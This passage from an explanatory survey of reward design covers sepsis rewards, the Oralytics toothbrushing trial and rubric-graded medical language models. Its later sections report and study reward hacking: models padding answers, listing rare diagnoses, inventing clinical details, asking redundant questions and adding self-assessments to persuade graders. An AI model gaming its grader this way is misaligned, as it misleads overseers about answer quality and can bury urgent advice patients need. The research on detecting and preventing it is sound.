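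Xu and colleagues say that the agent can't collect reward by keeping a patient stable, and this follows from the formula. Even without the time decay, an hour at a constant potential of 0.8 earns 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.008. They also say that the reward favors shorter stays. This is true if the patient's final condition is the same, because a later end shrinks the final potential.

The total depends on the patient's condition at the end of the episode and on when the episode ends, but not on when the patient improved, so their claim that the agent must stabilize patients early does not follow. The next table uses the sample sepsis reward, in which the potential halves every 48 hours and γ is 0.99 per hour. It leaves out the starting potential and the penalty for treatment.

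| Course | Final term |
|---|---|
| Full recovery at hour 6, record ends at hour 72 | 0.17 |
| Full recovery at hour 70, record ends at hour 72 | 0.17 |
| Full recovery, leaves at hour 24 | 0.56 |
| Death at hour 24, last potential 0.4 before decay | 0.22 |

Recovering 64 hours sooner adds no reward unless the record also ends sooner. Many sepsis records end because the study window closes 48 hours after diagnosis, regardless of treatment. If anything, the formula rewards waiting, because discounting reduces the penalty for a dose by 38% if it is given 48 hours later.

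The incentive for a short stay applies even when the patient dies. In the table, a patient who dies after a day gets a higher reward than one who fully recovers by hour 72. The potential of 0.4 is plausible for a dying patient because up to a third of the sample's potential comes from fresh measurements, and staff measure dying patients often.

The penalty for treatment is large by comparison. In the sample, each hour of the lowest dose of one drug subtracts 0.0625, so three hours at the start subtract 0.19, more than a full recovery at hour 72 adds. An agent that followed this reward alone would give such a patient almost no drugs. The training algorithm prevents that extreme by keeping the agent close to what clinicians did, but Xu and colleagues report that agents trained on researchers' rewards still tended to give higher doses than medR's. They regard medR's lower doses as welcome restraint,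 but the formula would produce lower doses whether or not they were good for patients.

### Language models as direct scorers

Xu and colleagues also used a language model as the reward. GPT-OSS-20B received a patient's whole record, including whether the patient survived, and divided +15 or −15 among the steps it rated most important. In sepsis, the resulting policy scored −17.86, compared with −12.44 for medR with the same model. Xu and colleagues conclude that language models recognize abnormal values but are poor at identifying which decisions caused an outcome, partly because including the outcome in the record biases their assessments.

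Outside sepsis the evidence is weaker. The intervals overlap for ventilation, and direct scoring did about as well as medR on kidney therapy when both used the same model. With GPT-OSS-20B, agreement with doctors' dialysis doses was 50.6% for direct scoring and 53.8% for medR, a difference well within the margin of error. The paper also reports a gap of more than 15 percentage points, but this compares direct scoring using GPT-OSS-20B with medR using GPT-4, which reached 66.4%.

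The larger model in Tan and colleagues' study judged whole courses of illness nearly as well as doctors did. This is easier than dividing credit among individual doses, which even doctors would find hard from a record alone.

Language models were unreliable when they wrote reward code unaided. Given only a task description and a list of measurements, GPT-5 wrote a sepsis reward whose policy scored −28.68, and Qwen3-Max wrote one whose policy scored −15.17. With medR's fixed form and selection process, the choice of language model made almost no difference in sepsis.

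### Reward design as research

Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, in *Reward the Reward Designer* (2025), argue that reward design is the bottleneck for reinforcement learning in clinical decisions. They want researchers to benchmark and publish reward functions as contributions in their own right. At present, a reward function usually gets a few lines in a paper about something else. Luo and colleagues had already noted that sepsis studies include clinical risk scores in their rewards but weight them differently.

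The two 2026 studies show why a common test would help. Both trained agents on data from sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV, and both included a reward for survival alone. Tan and colleagues judged policies by recorded outcomes and found that the policy trained on this reward was as closely linked to survival as any other. Xu and colleagues used a language model's reward to judge policies, and the survival-only policy scored lowest of all those trained. The studies also differed somewhat in their patients and algorithms.

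A benchmark would need to set its outcomes before anyone trained an agent and include records from more than one group of patients. Xu and colleagues planned to compare medR with a ventilation reward based on ventilator-free days, like IntelliLung's, but replaced that reward because it gave too little feedback to train an agent efficiently on their patients' data.

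## A toothbrushing app whose reward was used in a clinical trial

The medical agents described so far learned from old records or in simulators. The agent in Oralytics, a smartphone app for people at risk of dental disease, learned while participants in a clinical trial were using the app. Twice a day, an hour before the participant's usual brushing time, the agent decides whether to send a message that encourages brushing. If it sends one, another program picks the message at random. The message may contain an offer of a gift for the participant or for a charity, a question, or feedback on recent brushing. An electric toothbrush with sensors records how the participant brushes.

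### The reward and its cost term

Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define the true objective as a participant's total brushing quality over 70 days, or 140 decisions. The quality of one session is

Q = min(B − P, 180)

where B is the number of seconds spent brushing and P the number of seconds spent pressing too hard. Dentists recommend 120 seconds. The cap means that brushing for longer than three minutes earns nothing extra, although three minutes still scores 50% more than the recommended two. The team left out how evenly people brush the four quarters of the mouth, because the toothbrush had captured this in only 82% of sessions in a pilot. Two minutes on the front teeth therefore score the same as two minutes on the whole mouth.

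The agent is a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that estimates how each action affects the next reward and ignores everything later, as if the discount factor were 0. An agent that planned ahead would have to learn how messages change people's later behavior, and the designers doubted that 140 noisy measurements per person would be enough for that. But people who get too many messages may start to ignore them. The designers therefore subtract a cost C from the reward:

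R = Q − C

C = ξ₁ × [B̄ > 111 and Ā > 0.5] + ξ₂ × [Ā > 0.8] if the agent sends a message, and 0 if it doesn't

Each square bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. Ā is the share of the last 14 decisions at which the agent sent a message, and B̄ is the average brushing quality over the same week. Recent sessions count more in both averages, from 4% for the oldest to 11% for the latest. The weights ξ₁ and ξ₂ (xi) are in seconds of brushing.

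The condition with ξ₁ is based on the belief that people who already brush well get annoyed sooner, so their cost starts when messages arrive more than half the time. The threshold of 111 seconds is the median brushing time from an earlier study. The condition with ξ₂ is based on the belief that anyone will tire of messages that arrive more than 80% of the time. Experts in dentistry and behavior chose these thresholds.

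The Bellman equation justifies the cost term C. For an agent that plans ahead, sending a message is best if the immediate gain in brushing exceeds the loss in future value. For a bandit trained on R, it is best if the immediate gain exceeds C, so C stands in for the future loss. Potential-based shaping couldn't replace C, because with a bandit's discount factor of 0 the shaping term is −Φ(s), which is the same whether or not the agent sends a message.

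### A message that helps today

Suppose a participant has recently averaged 115 seconds and received messages 60% of the time. A message tonight would add 10 seconds of brushing, but it would also make the participant 20 percentage points more likely to ignore all messages next week. If next week's seven messages would otherwise add 10 seconds each, the expected loss is 0.2 × 70 = 14 seconds. The table uses ξ₁ = 80, the weight chosen for the trial.

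| | No cost term | Cost term | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain tonight | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Deduction or later loss | 0 | 80 | 14 |
| Total | 10 | −70 | −4 |
| Better choice | Send | Don't send | Don't send |

The cost term leads to the right choice here, but 80 greatly overestimates the loss. Even a message certain to make the participant ignore all of next week's messages would lose only 70 seconds of brushing. If tonight's message raised the chance of this by 5 percentage points instead of 20, the expected loss would be 3.5 seconds and sending would be right, but the cost term would still discourage it. With a weight this large, the cost term works almost like a ban on sending messages above the threshold.

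The agent also can't learn the penalty exactly. It fits a linear model to the rewards, in which the benefit of a message rises or falls steadily with recent brushing and recent messages. This model can't represent a jump at 50% or a condition that requires both good brushing and many messages. A penalty for messages to good brushers can therefore lower the estimated benefit of messages to other people, especially since all participants share one model.

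### Choosing the weights in a test bed

The designers chose the weights by simulation. Their first test bed used data from 13 people in an earlier study, ROBAS 3. For each person, they fitted one model of whether the person brushes and another of how long. Nobody in that study had received messages, so the designers had to assume how much a message would help. They also assumed that a message could never make the next session worse.

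In the simulation, a participant who received too many messages became less responsive for a week. The effect of messages fell to 80%, 50% or 0% of its original size, depending on the version of the simulation. If messages had become less frequent by the end of the week, the participant recovered. Trella and colleagues tried values of ξ₁ and ξ₂ from 0 to 180 and ran 100 simulated trials for each pair. They judged the results by brushing quality, without the cost term, both on average and for the participant at the 25th percentile.

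Having no cost term gave the worst result in every version of the test. In the harshest version, average quality was about 84 seconds without the cost term and about 96 with the best weights, according to the heat maps in the paper as published in 2023. But the test was partly circular, because the simulated participants lost interest under the same conditions and thresholds that trigger the cost. The result shows that the cost term works if the experts are right about burden, but not whether they are right. A better test would have included simulated participants who tire at a different threshold, such as 30%, or who never tire.

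For participants at the 25th percentile, the best ξ₁ was 0. Trella and colleagues explain that these people rarely brushed well enough to trigger the ξ₁ penalty. That can't be the whole explanation, because the size of a penalty they rarely triggered would hardly matter to them. Penalties for messages to good brushers may also have lowered the shared model's estimates for everyone.

According to *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the team first set both weights to 100, and later reduced them to 80 and 40. In a 35-day pilot with nine people, those who had recently received more messages brushed longer, so there was no sign that the messages were a burden. But the pilot data also suggested that messages reduced brushing, which the team considered nonsensical. They had little confidence in either finding, so they chose the lower weights as a compromise.

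By then the researchers had a larger test bed, with 31 people and twelve versions, and had assumed smaller benefits from messages. The best and worst pairs of weights now differed by only about 1 to 3 seconds in average brushing quality. The standard error in similar simulations was about half a second, so chance alone could produce a spread of more than 2 seconds among 100 pairs, unless every pair was simulated with the same random draws. The test bed therefore gave little reason to prefer 80 and 40 to many other pairs.

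The team was less even-handed when it used the pilot to set the agent's starting estimates. For a morning message to someone with middling levels of recent brushing and messages, the pilot data gave an effect of −57 seconds, nearly cancelled by another 53 if the person had opened the app the day before. The designers set the −57 to 0 because they believed that messages can't do immediate harm, but they kept the 53. The agent's starting estimate was therefore that messages would add almost a minute of brushing for anyone who had opened the app the previous day.

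### The trial

The main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles for 70 days each. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 72 of them, because an engineering fault had corrupted the other seven people's data.

The agent updated its model every Sunday with everyone's data. The probability that it sent a message always stayed between 20% and 80%. The probability was about 30% if the model predicted with little uncertainty that a message would make no difference, and nearly 80% if it predicted a 10-second gain with similar certainty. Until 15 people had joined, the agent used only its starting estimates.

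The phone could receive new decisions only when the participant opened the app, so each morning the agent prepared a schedule for the next 70 days. The schedule was based on current data for the first day and partly outdated data for the rest of the first two weeks. After that, it sent messages at random with 50% probability. Someone who stopped opening the app because of too many messages would eventually get messages half the time, regardless of the cost term for burden. Staff tried to prevent this by texting people who hadn't opened the app for five days, and calling them if that didn't help.

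Other faults came from the software around the agent. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which a server didn't wait long enough for the agent's decisions and gave some participants blank schedules. Staff noticed that few people had any messages scheduled, and engineers fixed the fault on the next business day. If nobody had noticed, the agent could have learned, from messages that never arrived, that messages didn't work. The agent's own service also went down twice, for two days each time, affecting 23 people and then 24. Their phones kept using the last schedule they had received.

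### What the agent learned

Participants didn't brush at all in 48% of sessions. When they did brush, their average quality was 131 seconds, which already met the two-minute recommendation, so most of the room for improvement was in getting them to brush.

An agent that picks actions partly at random can appear to have learned something by luck. To check for this, Trella and colleagues built a simulator from the trial data and made messages useless in one kind of situation at a time. For each of 16 situations, they simulated the trial 500 times and compared the agent's estimates with those from the real trial. They highlighted three of the situations.

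| Time | Recent brushing quality | Recent messages | Opened app the day before | Agent's estimate | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 28 seconds | 20% | No | Messages help | Unlikely |
| Morning | 100 seconds | 45% | Yes | Messages don't help | Unlikely |
| Morning | 28 seconds | 45% | No | Messages help | Probably |

In the second row, the designers had mistakenly given the agent a starting estimate that strongly favored sending messages to people who had opened the app, and live data corrected it.

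The evidence is still limited. All 16 situations share one model with five estimated effects, so they are far from 16 independent tests. The check also covers only what the agent learned, not whether participants brushed better because of it. In another simulation, sharing one model among all participants produced an average brushing quality of 69.7 seconds, compared with 69.4 for separate models, a difference too small to matter for dental health.

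The trial provides even less evidence about the cost term. At three quarters of the decisions, the rate of recent messages was at or below 45%, so neither condition for the cost could hold. Average brushing was also at or below about 100 seconds three quarters of the time, and the ξ₁ condition needed 111. The cost may have helped to keep messages infrequent, but the default probability of about 30% would have had much the same effect. Every participant had the same reward function, so the trial can't separate the effect of the cost from that of the default probability.

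The conference version of the trial paper, published in 2025, reports the same kind of analysis of the agent. The planned primary analysis, of whether sending a message improves the next brushing session, was left for later work. A randomized trial with 230 participants was due to start in January 2026 and finish in September 2027, according to Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*. The control group gets ordinary instruction and standard feedback for 19 weeks, while the other group also gets personalized coaching and small incentives, according to Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*. That comparison can show whether the coaching and incentives work together, but testing the agent itself would require a group that gets the same coaching with messages sent at random.

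### Learning live instead of from hospital records

Oralytics avoids several problems that make intensive care difficult for reinforcement learning. Its agent gets a measurement after every decision, which makes credit assignment much easier. The 72 participants provided about 10,000 of these measurements. Unlike an offline agent, it can also correct its overestimates by acting on them and seeing what happens.

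The agent also records the exact probability of each decision and chooses at random whether to send the message, which avoids the confounding in hospital records. Because the probability of sending stays between 20% and 80%, a researcher estimating the immediate effect of another policy never has to give a decision more than five times its normal weight. In the sepsis records, nearly every patient had a weight of zero.

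This is possible because an unwanted message is only a nuisance. A hospital couldn't ignore an agent's best judgment about vasopressors in a fifth of cases just to collect better data. Live learning also makes the reward harder to change. Trella and colleagues had to register the algorithm in advance and keep it fixed so that others could replicate the trial. They couldn't tune the reward by trial and error on participants, which made the test bed especially important.

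Each new session improves the agent's estimate of how messages affect brushing, but the formula for the cost term C stays fixed, even if people tire of messages much sooner or later than the experts expected. Researchers could use the trial's random variation in messages to check this afterward. They could compare how people respond to a message after a week with many messages and after a week with few, then use the results to set the thresholds and weights.

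## Medical language models trained on doctors' grading criteria

The Oralytics agent got a toothbrush reading after every decision. Designers of medical language models have no comparable measurement of what happens to a patient after a chatbot answers a question, so they reward the text of the answer.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, the text so far is the state, and the finished answer is an episode. A grader, usually another language model, then gives the whole answer one score. The most common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is one of the policy gradient methods described earlier, which make answers with above-average scores more likely. GRPO compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same question, so if they all score the same, the model learns nothing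 from that question.

### Checking answers against a key

The simplest reward checks the model's answers to exam questions. NAVER, a South Korean internet company, describes a typical version in its *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026). A program extracts the model's final answer, ignores capitalization and punctuation, and gives 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. When the task is to name a diagnosis, a second model checks whether a mismatch is only a difference in wording.

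A reward for a correct final answer is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it is sparse, and a lucky guess earns as much as careful reasoning. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model can reach the right answer while leaving out essential evidence or departing from guidelines. The reward also depends on format, because a program can't credit a correct answer that it fails to find. In NAVER's tests, the medical model L1-30B-A5B used the required format so rarely that the team instead scored the option letter at the start of its answer.

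Free-text diagnoses give a model more ways to earn reward without diagnosing correctly. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models listed rare diseases in every case, since one would occasionally be right, and gave diagnoses vague enough to match many diseases. The researchers added a penalty for diagnoses that contradict the case, such as one that is impossible for the patient's sex. To catch vague diagnoses, they compared each diagnosis with related but wrong ones that doctors had considered in the original case, since a diagnosis that matches most of those is too broad to be useful.

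### A rubric with five criteria

Most health questions have no answer key. Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, hit their head last night, still has a headache, and asks whether ibuprofen is safe. Warfarin makes bleeding inside the skull more likely, so the patient needs an emergency assessment. An illustrative rubric for grading the reply might have five criteria.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
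|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to go to an emergency department now | +8 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advises against ibuprofen | +5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lists warning signs, such as vomiting or confusion | +4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests acetaminophen instead | +3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Says the headache is probably harmless | −5 | No | No | No |
| Score | | 8/20 = 0.40 | 12/20 = 0.60 | 20/20 = 1.00 |

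An answer's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available. Answer A is two sentences telling the patient to go to the hospital. Answer B is a page about headaches and painkillers that recommends seeing a doctor if the symptoms get worse. B scores higher, although A is the answer that might save the patient's life.

Answer C covers every warning that could apply to falls, headaches, warfarin and painkillers, but doesn't mention the emergency department until its fourteenth paragraph. It gets full marks because the rubric doesn't penalize length or poor order. Practicing clinicians write shorter answers. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, experts' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500.

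For their soccer team, Andre and Teller avoided the kind of problem seen with Answer B by making each credit worth more than all the lesser ones combined. Raising the emergency criterion from 8 points to 13 would do the same here, but Answer C would still score highest.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is the main test that grades medical answers against criteria written by doctors. It has 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria (*Baichuan-M2*, 2025). The physicians worked in 60 countries (*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, 2025). The conversations cover seven themes, including emergency referrals and asking for missing information. The 1,000 hardest conversations form HealthBench Hard. A newer test, HealthBench Professional, has 525 conversations that physicians wrote while trying out an assistant for clinicians.

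A model decides whether each answer meets each criterion, so the scores depend on how well that model agrees with doctors. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares graders on 34 criteria for which HealthBench has doctors' verdicts. It measures agreement with balanced F1, which is 1 for perfect agreement and at most about 0.5 for coin flips. GPT-4.1, HealthBench's original grader, scored 0.71, and the average doctor scored 0.65. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer grader, scored 0.62.

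A good model grader therefore agrees with doctors about as well as doctors agree with each other, which is not very well. The comparison also used ordinary answers, and as with the proxies in the insulin and traffic simulations, agreement may not hold once a model has been trained to satisfy the grader.

### From test to reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics of this kind as a training signal. An answer key is a special case of their reward, equivalent to a rubric with a single criterion. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions. GPT-4o, rather than doctors, wrote the criteria, an average of 7.5 per question, using a reference answer to each question as a stand-in for expert guidance. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them.

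The team tried two ways to turn a rubric into a reward. In the *explicit* version, the grader judges each criterion separately and a formula adds up the weights: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In the *implicit* version, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. The implicit version did best overall. On HealthBench, it beat a reward based on a 1-to-10 mark given without a rubric by up to 31%.

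A second experiment trained models on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others. All the rubric rewards in the table are implicit.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Mark from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Mark from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
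| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the gain came from the reference answer. When the grader already had a reference answer, adding a rubric raised the score by only about 4 points, and criteria written by physicians did no better than criteria written by a model. The test also used the same kind of rubric as the training, and in the main experiment GPT-4o-mini graded both, so a model that learned to exploit that grader's mistakes would have scored well on the test too.

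### Simulated patients and new criteria

Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, built a larger system for Baichuan-M2, its 32-billion-parameter model. The system's patient simulator combines real medical records with a personality and a social background, so a simulated patient might withhold information or refuse an expensive treatment. One part of the simulator writes the patient's replies, another checks them against the record, and a third determines when the conversation ends.

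A second model writes the rubrics. Medical experts chose the example criteria it learned from and gave each a weight from −10 to 10. The team reports that the model's criteria matched the experts' 92.7% of the time. But GPT-4.1 counted two criteria as a match if they concerned the same aspect of the answer, even if their requirements differed.

Baichuan-M2 went through three stages of reinforcement learning, training first on questions with definite answers, then on open-ended questions graded with rubrics, and finally on conversations with simulated patients. For these conversations, the rubric model wrote new criteria as each one developed. Baichuan-M2 scored 34.7 on HealthBench Hard, more than any other open model at the time. It had also learned from millions of examples before reinforcement learning, so the score doesn't show how much the rubrics contributed.

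The rubric stage made answers longer because the model tried to cover everything. The team added a bonus of 4 / √(length) for good answers, given only when the group as a whole scored well enough. If length is in tokens, an answer of 400 tokens earns 0.2 and one of 1,600 tokens earns 0.1. Rubric scores run from 0 to 1, so if the shorter answer qualifies for the bonus, it can score slightly less than 0.1 lower on the rubric and still earn a higher total reward. *Baichuan-M2* reports that answers became shorter while scores kept rising.

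Five months later, *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes the company's next model, called the earlier method "highly susceptible" to reward hacking. Models became wordy, used defensive stock phrases and invented clinical details. The developers blamed rubrics written from the question alone, because a model could learn to predict them.

### Rewarding each step

Rewarding the reasoning can also discourage shortcuts. GUIDER, the method in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards*, compares a model's intermediate decisions with clinical guidelines. Different guidelines can lead to the same treatment by different routes, so a reward based on only one route would penalize a model that correctly followed another. GUIDER therefore averages the reward over several routes, giving more weight to those that score better.

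The model receives this reward only if its final answer is correct. This prevents it from collecting points for plausible steps that lead to the wrong treatment. However, good reasoning that reaches a wrong answer because of one late mistake receives nothing, so on hard cases the reward is as sparse as one based only on the final answer.

*FaithMed* (2026) describes a reward that depends less on the final answer. A grader judges each step by the criteria that apply to it, such as whether the model searches for the right evidence or appraises what it found. Training then compares each step with others in similar situations. *MedCEG* (2025) combines scores for reasoning, the correct answer and the required format. Part of its reasoning score is the share of essential concepts that the model mentions. Mentioning inessential concepts doesn't lower that share, so padding can raise the reward here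 too.

### What models learn to exploit

A poor answer can score highly because the grader misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished these two faults in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models then checked the graders' decisions. On medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority 82.9% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed 92.1% of the time.

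With the weak grader, the share of newly credited criteria that all three judges rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% by the end. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes. They gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, credited points that the answers never stated, or accepted related ideas in place of the required ones. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its improvement.

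Using a strong grader in training did not fix the rubric's flaws. The three judges preferred the model trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

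A likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, while less than 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues present the link as a correlation and did not test rubrics with a different balance.

Models can also address the grader directly. Mahmoud and colleagues cite work on instruction following by Yun He and colleagues, in which models added long assessments of their own answers to persuade the grader that the answers met the criteria.

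### A baby with a fever

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* examines how graders add up the criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with the usual weighted sum as the reward, then scored its HealthBench answers in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on each conversation's own detailed criteria, the kind of score used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on a smaller set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. One example is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

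Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, and answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion was that the emergency referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training. They made small changes to the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and graded the edited answers. Naming an item from the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test changed it by only 0.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed it by 1.1, more than either of those harmful edits. A designer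 could run this test on any rubric in an afternoon, much as Knox and colleagues checked driving rewards by hand.

Physicians wrote the held-out criteria, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied them, and the size of the drop depends on the grader. DeepSeek recorded a drop of 28.1 points, while a grader related to the one used in training recorded only 8.2. DeepSeek's agreement with physicians was also lowest on criteria for complex responses, which may affect its grading of very long answers. When models judged the answers without a rubric, they still usually chose the untrained model's, with DeepSeek doing so in 66% of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%, excluding ties. A blind comparison by doctors would be much stronger evidence, and a drop this large could be detected with relatively few answers.

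### Is length the problem?

Longer answers tend to score higher. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared answers to the same medical question under the same grader and found that doubling the length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better on one set of questions. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), asking two models for more detail was enough to raise their scores.

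Graders don't seem to reward length for its own sake. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) compared two families of models and found almost identical average scores, 0.868 and 0.875, although one family's answers were 2.3 times as long as the other's. On any one question, longer answers scored higher because they met more criteria. This is more reassuring for testing than for training, where a model can learn to meet criteria that hardly matter to the patient.

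Length limits therefore don't fix the underlying problem. Halving the maximum length in the Qwen3-4B experiment made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only from 26.0 to 27.1. The shorter answers still left out or obscured the important advice.

HealthBench Professional adjusts for length by deducting 2.94 points per 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000. The reply about the baby's fever would lose 26 points. Developers can tune their systems to this rule as well. *MDIA* (2026) describes instructions that cut a system's average answer from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, which alone reduces the deduction by 4.7 points. The system's answers scored worst when they were shorter than 2,000 characters, because they left out important content.

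### Changing how the points add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a remedy called ProRubric. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a *failure clause*, which cancels the group's points if, for example, the answer delays urgent care.

The warfarin rubric's criteria can be put into three groups. The emergency advice and the ban on calling the headache harmless form one group worth 13 points, the two criteria about painkillers form a second worth 8, and the warning signs form a third worth 4. Answer A now scores 13/25 = 0.52 and Answer B 12/25 = 0.48, so the safer answer scores higher. Answer C still gets full marks unless a failure clause forbids burying the emergency advice, in which case it scores 0.48.

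| Training of Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, plus a criterion for staying on the question | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |
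| Weighted sum, strong penalty for leaving the original model | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Grouping helps, but ProRubric does no better than asking the grader for one overall mark, as Gunjal and colleagues did in their implicit version. The added criterion helps more, but it rewards nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so some of that gain comes from training on what the test measures. Every reward in the table left appropriateness below the untrained model's level. The penalty for diverging from the original model came closest to that level, mainly because it prevented most of the learning.

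Plain imitation did better than any of them. The same model, trained to copy answers that other researchers had each picked as the best of six by rubric score, reached 66.3 on appropriateness and about the same HealthBench score as ProRubric. Picking the best of six ordinary answers gives a model far less opportunity to exploit a flawed rubric than hundreds of rounds of reinforcement learning. However, imitation lowered the model's accuracy on medical exam questions by 5.7 points.

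### Penalties, fact checks and refreshed rubrics

Most rubrics mainly reward a response for what it includes. Gunjal and colleagues tried adding negative criteria, which they call pitfall criteria, but their model scored 37.2% with or without them. They suspect that a language model writing a rubric in advance is poor at guessing which mistakes another model will make.

Baichuan-M3's negative criteria come from the model's own mistakes. A program looks for answers that score well but have hidden faults, and drafts a criterion to penalize each fault. Human experts check the criterion, which is added to the rubric only if the fault is common and removed once the model stops committing it. In conversations with simulated patients, the model had raised its score by asking redundant questions, so the reward for a turn that repeats a question is now multiplied by about 0.1.

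To discourage invented details, another program splits each answer into separate claims and checks them against medical sources. The reward becomes

R = rubric score − λ × (share of claims that are false or unconfirmed)

where λ is close to 0 for rubric scores below 0.75 and close to 1 above 0.95. The developers wanted the model to learn to give useful answers before worrying about errors, because a constant penalty had made it too cautious.

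Under this formula, whenever more than about a fifth of the claims are false, the model earns a higher reward by giving a less complete answer, even if it is just as inaccurate. For example, if 30% of the claims are false, an answer with a rubric score of 0.75 earns 0.75, while one with a rubric score of 0.95 earns only 0.65. These figures are calculated from the formula, not reported in the paper.

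A model can also lower the share of false claims by adding true but trivial ones. The designers tried to prevent this by giving central claims more weight, but they measure how central a claim is by its similarity to the closest sentence in the answer. A trivial claim closely resembles the sentence it came from, so it can still get nearly full weight.

Baichuan-M3 scored 44.4 on HealthBench Hard, up from 34.7. It also beat experienced doctors by more than 20 points at taking a patient's history in a simulated clinic that the company built. The clinic's checklist averages 29 items per case. Either the doctors left out a great deal that mattered, or the checklist rewards more questions than a consultation needs.

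### Scores in late 2026

The *KMed-31B Technical Report*, from November 2026, has the most recent broad comparison, although it leaves out the newest general-purpose models. All the models in the table reason before they answer. An asterisk marks a score reported by the model's own developer, who may have used a different grader. MedXpertQA is a set of difficult exam questions.

| Model | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional | MedXpertQA |
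|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 51.5 | 59.2 | 58.6 |
| Baichuan-M4 | 49.7* | 55.1* | – |
| Baichuan-M3 | 44.4* | 48.6 | 38.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.3 | 69.2 | 62.3 |
| Cura 1T | 36.8* | 66.2* | 60.0* |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 36.1 | 66.5 | 59.5 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 34.7* | 46.6 | 27.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT (KMed's starting point) | 23.8 | 42.0 | 58.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.1 | 49.3 | 71.3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the best exam score and the worst score on HealthBench Hard, so the two rewards evidently train different skills. Training on one can lower performance on the other. For ConRub-Med, an earlier model cited in the report, rubric training raised the HealthBench Hard score from 9.5 to 33.2 but lowered the MedXpertQA score from 22.4 to 17.6.

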